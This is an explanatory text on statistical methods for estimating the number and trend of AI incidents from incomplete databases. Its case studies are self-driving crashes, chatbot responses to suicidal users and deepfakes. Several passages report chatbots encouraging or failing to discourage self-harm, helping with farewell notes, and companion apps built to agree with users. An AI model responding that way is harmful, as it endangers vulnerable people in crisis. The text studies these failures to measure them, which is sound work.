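A single multiplier gives wrong estimates when the database mixes harms with very different chances of being reported. In the earlier example, the database recorded 20 of 1,020 harms, which suggests a multiplier of 51. Multiplying the ten recorded severe incidents by 51 would give 510 severe harms instead of the actual 20.

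Weighting gives each recorded incident its own multiplier, which is 1 divided by its reporting probability, pᵢ:

estimated total = Σ 1 / pᵢ

Each reported minor incident counts as 1/0.01, or 100, and each reported severe one as 1/0.5, or 2. The ten minor incidents then represent 1,000 harms and the ten severe ones represent 20, which are the true totals.

The method works here because the example supplies the probabilities. In practice an analyst has to estimate them, and small ones need the most care. If the database recorded 0.5% of minor harms instead of 1%, the estimate would double to 2,000. Even with the right probability, the estimate is uncertain because of chance. The Poisson interval for ten events runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so the estimate for minor harms would range from 480 to 1,840.

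Weighting also assumes that every harm had some chance of being recorded. If an employer never reveals that software screens its applicants, no applicant can report a wrongful rejection by the software. Giving more weight to reported rejections at other employers would account for these applicants only by assuming that their employer wrongly rejects people at the same rate.

### Capture–recapture

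Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of patients. Suppose that one database has 200 incidents of some kind, another has 150, and 50 are in both. The second database found 50 of the first one's 200, or 25%. If it also found 25% of all incidents, its 150 are a quarter of the total:

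N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (200 × 150) / 50 = 600

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number they share. Chapman's version of the formula is less biased when the overlap is small:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (201 × 151) / 51 − 1 ≈ 594

The two databases together contain 300 different incidents, so about half of the estimated total are in neither. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 480 to 708.

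Both lists must cover the same period and use the same case definition. The analyst also has to match records across the two lists correctly, which is as hard here as when merging databases. Overlooking ten of the 50 matches would raise the simple estimate from 600 to 750. Being on one list must also not make an incident more likely to be on the other.

AI incident databases fail this last condition because they draw on the same news coverage. Suppose that 600 incidents happened but newspapers covered only 300. One database includes 200 of those 300 and the other independently includes 150. They will share about 100, and the formula gives 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. This is the correct number of incidents in the newspapers, but it leaves out the 300 that newspapers did not cover. If famous stories are also more likely to enter both databases, they might share 130, and the estimate falls to 231.

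*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AIID and the AIAAIC repository both take their incidents mainly from news and trade media. Adding the OECD's monitor as a third list would not help much, because statisticians could then model how strongly each pair of lists overlaps but could not detect a dependence that all three share, such as reliance on the press.

Differences in severity cause the same error even when the lists are independent. Suppose two databases each record 1% of the 1,000 minor harms and 50% of the 20 severe harms from the earlier example, so each has 20 incidents. On average they share five severe incidents and 0.1 minor ones, so the estimate is 20 × 20 / 5.1, or about 78, when the true total is 1,020. Estimating the severe harms separately gives the right answer, 20. For the minor harms, the two lists will usually share no incidents, and the simple formula would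 divide by zero.

An estimate can also be too high if two lists share too few cases. This can happen with a list of settlements and a list of news stories if companies settle some claims on condition that the victims stay silent.

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. Aviation researchers have much better records, but they too sometimes decline to make such estimates for accidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines accident records from many countries but offers no estimate, because the compilations that could have served as a second list for comparison were already among its sources.

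With few cases, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many appear in both lists. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm in the AIID and three in the OECD's monitor. Chapman's formula would give a total of 6 if the AIID also had all three of the monitor's cases, 13 if it had one, and 27 if it had none. All three totals are far below the researchers' own estimate of millions. A useful second list would have to come from a source other than the press, such as insurance claims or a hospital audit.

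### Allowing for late reports

Some incidents are missing from a database only because their reports haven't arrived yet, so counts for the most recent months are nearly always too low. Nowcasting corrects for this by dividing a recent count by the share of reports that would normally have arrived by now.

For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and a report. They fitted a curve in which half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, about 59% within 30 days, 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year, while a few take years. If a database has 12 incidents from 90 days ago, the nowcast (the estimated total once all reports arrive) is 12 / 0.74, or about 16. The researchers corrected the latest six months this way. Deepfake stories arrive much faster, with a median delay of one day since 2021.

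Nowcasting assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. An editor who spends a month searching old newspapers, as happened with the AIID's Kosovo incidents, adds many long delays to the data. If such delays don't recur, a model fitted to them will predict too many late reports. Abraham and colleagues list changing delays among the unsolved problems.

The correction must also use only the delay between an incident and its first report, because an incident enters the count with that report. Later articles about a lawsuit or an anniversary can follow for years, so including their delays would overstate how many incidents are still missing.

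A simpler approach is to wait for late reports. Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves three months between the end of a period and the search. Going by the curve for self-driving cars, about a quarter of reports would still be missing by then. Neither waiting nor nowcasting corrects for incidents that are never reported.

### When publicity brings in reports

Drug safety specialists use the term stimulated reporting for a surge of reports after a warning or a news story. A doctor who reads that a drug may damage the liver will look for liver damage, suspect the drug sooner and be more willing to file a report. Reports therefore rise even if the drug harms no more patients than before. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research that found a similar pattern at US airlines, where accidents helped to predict later increases in voluntary reports.

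Reporting of AI incidents is probably at least as sensitive to publicity. The lawsuit Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025 gave other bereaved families a reason to read old chat logs and journalists a reason to call those families. This may explain part of that year's rise in the AIID's self-harm entries.

When publicity raises the reporting rate, correcting for unreported incidents with an old multiplier can produce a larger error than not correcting at all. Suppose a harm happens 1,000 times a year and the database records 1% of cases, so the analyst multiplies the recorded count by 100. A famous lawsuit then raises the reporting rate to 3%. The database now records 30 cases, and the old multiplier gives an estimate of 3,000. That estimate is too high by 2,000, while the uncorrected count is too low by 970.

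Sorting the new reports by when the harm happened can help show whether publicity from the lawsuit caused the surge. If many describe events from before the lawsuit, people are at least partly catching up on old cases. Reports of a similar harm that received no publicity offer a second check. If they stayed flat, the surge is more likely to come from the publicity, although the publicized harm could also have become more common.

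*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but routine failures become less newsworthy, so fewer of them are reported. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. Companies' own figures have a different problem, because a company that spends more on detecting abuse will find more of it.

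Publicity for one harm can also make another seem to decline. In MIT's tracker, the share of incidents due to weak or unreliable AI fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving systems that generate images, video or voices grew to around half. The many new reports of deepfakes may have lowered the first share simply by raising the total, as in the example of false medical advice.

### When only a lower bound is possible

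A correction is hard to defend if nobody has measured how likely that kind of harm is to be reported and the only available lists of incidents share their sources. Analysts can sometimes publish a range instead, but Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or when experts can't agree on a range. They also don't infer a trend from a database with fewer than three matching incidents in either period.

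Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union list of ten documented cases, up to the end of 2024, in which police in the United States wrongly arrested someone after a false face match. Nobody knows how often state and local police run face recognition searches, and federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 by April 2023. Without an error rate or a reporting probability, an analyst can't turn either number into a total, and can defend only the claim that police wrongly arrested at least ten people.

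Mengesha and colleagues argue that a database is a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because under-reporting outweighs any double counting. That is plausible for a database as a whole, but a lower bound based on a few cases needs checking. With ten cases, one duplicate or one arrest unrelated to the software would make "at least ten" false. They also used a language model to estimate from six AIID entries for 2024 that there were between 15 and 71 wrongful arrests, and even the 15 remains an estimate until someone identifies 15 people.

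Lower bounds also can't be used to compare years or companies. If one company has at least three cases and another has at least nine, the first may still have caused more harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, makes no such comparisons, partly because companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in it. Ranking companies by its counts would penalise them for publishing their failures.

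## Separating more dangerous systems from more widely used ones

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether a technology was becoming more dangerous, because incidents can also rise when the technology is used more. Mengesha and colleagues cite 537 crash reports that US regulators received about self-driving cars in 2024, and 1,021 in 2025. Reports nearly doubled, but the cars' estimated mileage more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million miles. With mileage as the denominator, or measure of exposure, the rate fell from 9.4 reports per million miles to 5.5.

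### Choosing a denominator

A good denominator counts the occasions on which the harm could have happened. Each of the usual choices can mislead.

| Denominator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Miles | A mile through a busy city has more hazards than a mile of empty road, so a fleet that moves into cities can crash more often with the same software. |
| Users | If each person uses a chatbot twice as much, harm per user may double although each conversation is as safe as before. |
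| Conversations | One conversation may have two messages and another two thousand, and safeguards can weaken in long ones. |
| Installed tools | One copy of a program may sit unused while another runs a website with a million visitors. |

The denominator may also be a rough estimate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's 2025 mileage by dividing Waymo's miles by its share of the industry. They averaged two shares, 49% of all miles and 68% of crash reports. The second is a poor guide to mileage because it matches Waymo's share of miles only if Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors. The first share alone gives 4.4 reports per million miles, and the second alone gives 7.5. Both are below the 9.4 of 2024, so the conclusion holds with either share.

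The incident count and the denominator must also cover the same activity. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 self-driving incidents from the AIID by the 23.4 million miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024. The incidents came from several states, but the mileage covers only California. The resulting rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, and they suggest that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. The decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), though their explanation may still be right.

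### Monitoring questions and trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies both what to count and the denominator. It has four parts, abbreviated as SORT, and takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

| Part | What it fixes | In the question about chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
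| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year, here 2024 and then 2025 |

The subject and the opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm, here a bad response. Studying deaths would require other data, and deaths could follow a different trend.

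The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for both periods, using the strongest available evidence.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from one authoritative source | Crash reports that the law requires |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Self-driving mileage in 2025 |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a false face match, if experts can supply a range |
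| 4 | Abstain | AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms |

Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the less certain of the two estimates. Abstaining counts as a finding because it identifies data that somebody needs to collect.

Finally, the analyst compares the two trends and assigns one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently and consider regulation | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
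| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: keep watching in case safeguards fail | Receding: continue the current approach |

These labels leave out total harm. If exposure triples while the rate halves, the trajectory is Mitigating, but total harm has risen by 50%. The name "Mitigating" also suggests that safeguards are working, which the calculation can't show. A chatbot's first users may include many lonely people who talk to it for hours, while later users may mostly ask it for recipes. Harm per user would then fall even if the company had changed nothing.

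### The self-harm estimate

No public source counts the conversations that the self-harm question covers, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate. They took the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up for other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

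They then used OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Counting one conversation per user, that is roughly 365,000 conversations a week for December 2025.

Lastly, the researchers estimated from OpenAI's published test results how often the chatbot gave undesired responses. They put the rate at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The split within 2025 in this table follows from their user figures.

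| Period | Relevant conversations | Undesired share | Undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.0 million | 33% | 4.0 million |

Undesired responses rose by a factor of 1.67 while conversations rose by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 0.56 (1.67/3) of its earlier level. This makes the trajectory Mitigating.

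The yearly totals don't show when the change happened. These figures imply about 200,000 undesired responses a month in 2024, 450,000 in early 2025, and 115,000 by the last quarter. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of the year it had fallen below the 2024 average. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

### What the 58.6% means

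To show how uncertain the label is, the researchers gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 for harm means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. For exposure they used 1.5. A computer then draws random values for harm and exposure in both years, many times over, and classifies each draw by two quantities:

exposure trend = ln(E₂ / E₁)

harm-per-exposure trend = ln(H₂ / H₁) − ln(E₂ / E₁)

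Here H is harm, E is exposure, and the numbers mark the two years. A draw is unclassifiable if either trend is within 0.05 of zero, a change of about 5% or less.

The published result is 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating. The paper's formulas put about 82% of the draws in Mitigating, 14% in Escalating and 4% in neither. The model then subtracts the 14% from the 82% as a penalty for disagreement, which leaves about 69% as classifiable. It divides that 69% between Mitigating and Escalating in their original proportions and labels the rest Unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

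The model also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share. If they overestimated the number of users by half, total harm and total exposure would both be too high by half, but harm per conversation would not change. Nearly all the real uncertainty about that rate comes from the undesired shares, which depend on OpenAI's tests.

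For those tests, OpenAI selected conversations likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 60% and the millions of undesired responses are therefore probably far too high for ordinary conversations. The trend can still be right if errors fell by the same proportion in real use. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant responses fell by 65% in real use between August and October 2025, the last step in the trend. Its test shows a similar drop, from 23% to 9%.

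Other measurements show less improvement, so an analyst who had started from one of them would have reported a different trend. The fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired responses from the October model than from GPT-4o, an earlier default model. The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), failures on two other self-harm tests fell by a little under half between August and October.

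### If other chatbots did not improve

Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that OpenAI's figures hold for every provider. This matters more each year because ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Popular companion apps, which let users talk to invented characters, are designed to agree with the user. Google had not published a comparable share of users for Gemini by May 2026.

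Some evidence suggests that other companies improved too. In Anthropic's longer self-harm scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 78%, up from 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. For single messages with a clear risk, the newer models scored about 99% and Opus 4.1 scored 97%, so the size of even one company's improvement depends on the test.

The research nonprofit Transluce compared dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide. But most would still help with a farewell note or suicide-related fiction when they should have noticed the user's distress, sometimes while recommending a helpline in the same response. The count could change considerably depending on whether the definition of "fails to discourage" suicide includes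 such responses.

Harm rates still differ between providers. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found high-intensity harm in simulated crises at rates of 8–12% for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5.

To test how much the assumption matters, we can assume a pessimistic alternative in which ChatGPT improved as estimated and accounted for 60% of relevant conversations from August 2025, but 60% of every other chatbot's responses remained undesired.

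| | OpenAI's figures hold for all | Other chatbots did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired responses in 2025 | 4.0 million | 5.3 million |
| Harm per conversation, relative to 2024 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mitigating | 58.6% | 29% |
| Unclassifiable | 31.6% | 59% |
| Escalating | 9.8% | 12% |

The second column uses the same formulas and uncertainty factors as the first. Harm per conversation still falls, but the most likely label changes from Mitigating to Unclassifiable. The fall is therefore more certain than the label, provided that ChatGPT itself improved.

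Repeating the exercise for 2026 will be difficult. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long suicide and self-harm conversations improved by 50%, but it does not give the starting level or a new figure for how many users have such conversations.

### Six phases of an AI harm

Abraham and colleagues track a harm month by month instead of comparing two years. They borrow their phases from epidemiology, where "endemic" describes a disease that persists at a steady level.

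| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is steady and high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work, and incidents are few and mild |

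Software assigns each month a phase using the level of risk and its slope over three months. It measures the level in standard deviations from the average, so a month at 0 is typical and a month at +2 is unusually bad.

These rules are fragile when there are few incidents. The self-driving series has 75 incidents in 128 months, and 57% of the months have none. A month with one incident is about 0.4 standard deviations above average, so it can count as endemic and unmitigated if the threshold for "unmitigated" is 0.3, but as mitigated if the threshold is 0.5. Moving the threshold changes the label of 26 months, a fifth of the series. The paper gives the threshold as 0.3, but its published totals match 0.5.

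### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Their second case covers 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute for exposure. A star works much like a "like" on social media. The researchers added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use.

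A regression then predicted the number of incidents for each month:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × time² + d × media attention + ln(star index)

excess risk = ln(recorded incidents) − ln(expected incidents)

Media attention is measured by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". The last term of the first equation assumes that incidents double whenever the star index doubles, if nothing else changes.

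The software detected a break in March 2022. Excess risk averaged −0.83 standard deviations over the preceding 20 months and +0.43 over the next 43. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfakes moved from dormant to endemic without a temporary outbreak in between, and they link the break to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion. But both tools appeared on GitHub only in 2023, so they can't explain a break in March 2022.

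Recorded incidents increased from about 0.3 a month before the break to 6.5 after it, but it is much less clear that risk per tool increased. The regression already includes a curve over time, so "excess risk" measures how far a month departs from that curve. The scores also average zero over the whole series, so an unusually low stretch must be balanced by higher scores elsewhere.

The date of the break also depends on the settings. Other versions of the analysis put it in September 2021 or February 2022, and one that divides the series more finely starts the high-risk period in January 2023. All of them show higher risk later on, which is the researchers' main claim. But the finer version labels February to September 2025 "rare, mitigated", although those months averaged 13.2 incidents, the most in the series. The number of stars had grown so much that the software treated this many incidents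 as normal.

That label depends on the assumption that stars measure use. According to *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), developers star a project to show appreciation, to bookmark it, or because they use it. Only the last reason is direct evidence of use. Stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) identified about 6 million suspected fake stars from July 2019 to December 2024, with a surge in 2024. Most promoted short-lived malware, but some promoted AI projects. There is no evidence that anyone bought stars for the eight deepfake tools. If someone did, exposure would look too high and the risk per tool too low.

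The larger problem is that most people who make deepfakes probably never visit GitHub. The users who made thousands of sexual images with Grok needed only a social network account. A developer can also star a tool once and build it into an app for a million people. Stars show roughly when programmers became interested in a technology, which may help date its spread, but dividing the number of incidents by stars does not give a rate of harm per use.

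Small numbers also weaken the paper's claims about remedies. The paper compares the three months before TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 with the three months after, and reports that deepfake risk fell significantly. At the average rates of the time, those six months would have contained only one or two incidents.

### Experts or automatic labels

Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of experts should assign phases, with software output as one source of evidence. The labels the software derived from the AIID matched those from California's collision reports barely more often than they would have by chance.

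Experts can supply facts that incident counts leave out, such as whether anyone can act to stop a harm. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, Uber suspended its testing within nine days. But nobody could withdraw deepfake tools that users had already copied thousands of times. Two harms with identical charts of incident counts could therefore need very different responses.

The paper's evidence that experts choose better phases is thin. The researchers acted as the expert panel themselves, using AIID reports but not California's data. They excluded Teslas because a human was supervising them, and chose three events: Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion there, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. They say they identified two of the most important breaks in the California series this way.

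The nearest breaks are in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months away. The series has five breaks in about six years, so roughly three-quarters of months are within six months of a break. The researchers had also already analysed the California data, so it is hard to know what they would have chosen without it.

The researchers also assume part of the answer when they argue that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so changes in total risk must come mainly from miles driven. The assumption is plausible, but a panel that starts from it can't find out whether the cars have become more dangerous. The researchers accept that they identified changes in deployment rather than in the underlying risk.

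In a fairer test, several experts would read the AIID reports for a harm that has a reliable official record, without seeing that record. Each would assign phases independently, and someone else would compare their labels with one another, with the software's labels and with the official data.

The press can also report experts' public statements as stronger findings than the evidence supports. An AIID blog post in early 2026 described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later a Guardian headline cited a "study" as finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. A panel should publish its reasons and any dissent along with the phase, so that journalists can see how much of the conclusion is judgement.

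### When someone intends the harm

Exposure is hardest to measure when people cause harm deliberately. A self-driving car company knows how many miles its cars drove without a crash, but nobody has a similar record of scam calls that people ignored.

Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when studying AI-assisted attacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. They used annual reports from the telecoms company Verizon, which collects data on security incidents. Confirmed breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between two successive years, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. At the large firms, 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were breaches. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. A bank that stops an attack probably deals with it internally, so Verizon never hears about it. Without data on failed attacks,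 nobody can tell whether attacks became more frequent or more effective, so the researchers abstained from judging.

For deepfake investment scams, the choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and that number has barely changed, so complaints per online adult rose by about half. But if scammers made three times as many attempts, complaints per attempt fell by half. Although the number of online adults is easy to find, it only measures how many people could be targeted. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts probably grew faster than losses, but they did not consider the evidence good enough to classify the trend.

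Even a full count of attempts would not solve the problem, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose a gang uses cloned voices to call a million people at random, and 1,000 of them send money. The next year it buys a list of 50,000 people who have fallen for scams before and calls only them, and again 1,000 people send money. Exposure has fallen by 95% and harm per call has risen twentyfold, so the trajectory is Concentrating. The better list caused the rise in harm per call, but an analyst might attribute it to more convincing cloned voices.

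Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a crude estimate of how many people attackers target would be more useful than a precise count of everyone they could reach. Banks could contribute records of payments they blocked, and phone companies could set up decoy numbers and count the scam calls. Decoys would work better against a gang that dials at random than against one with a list of past victims, unless the phone companies got the decoy numbers onto the list.
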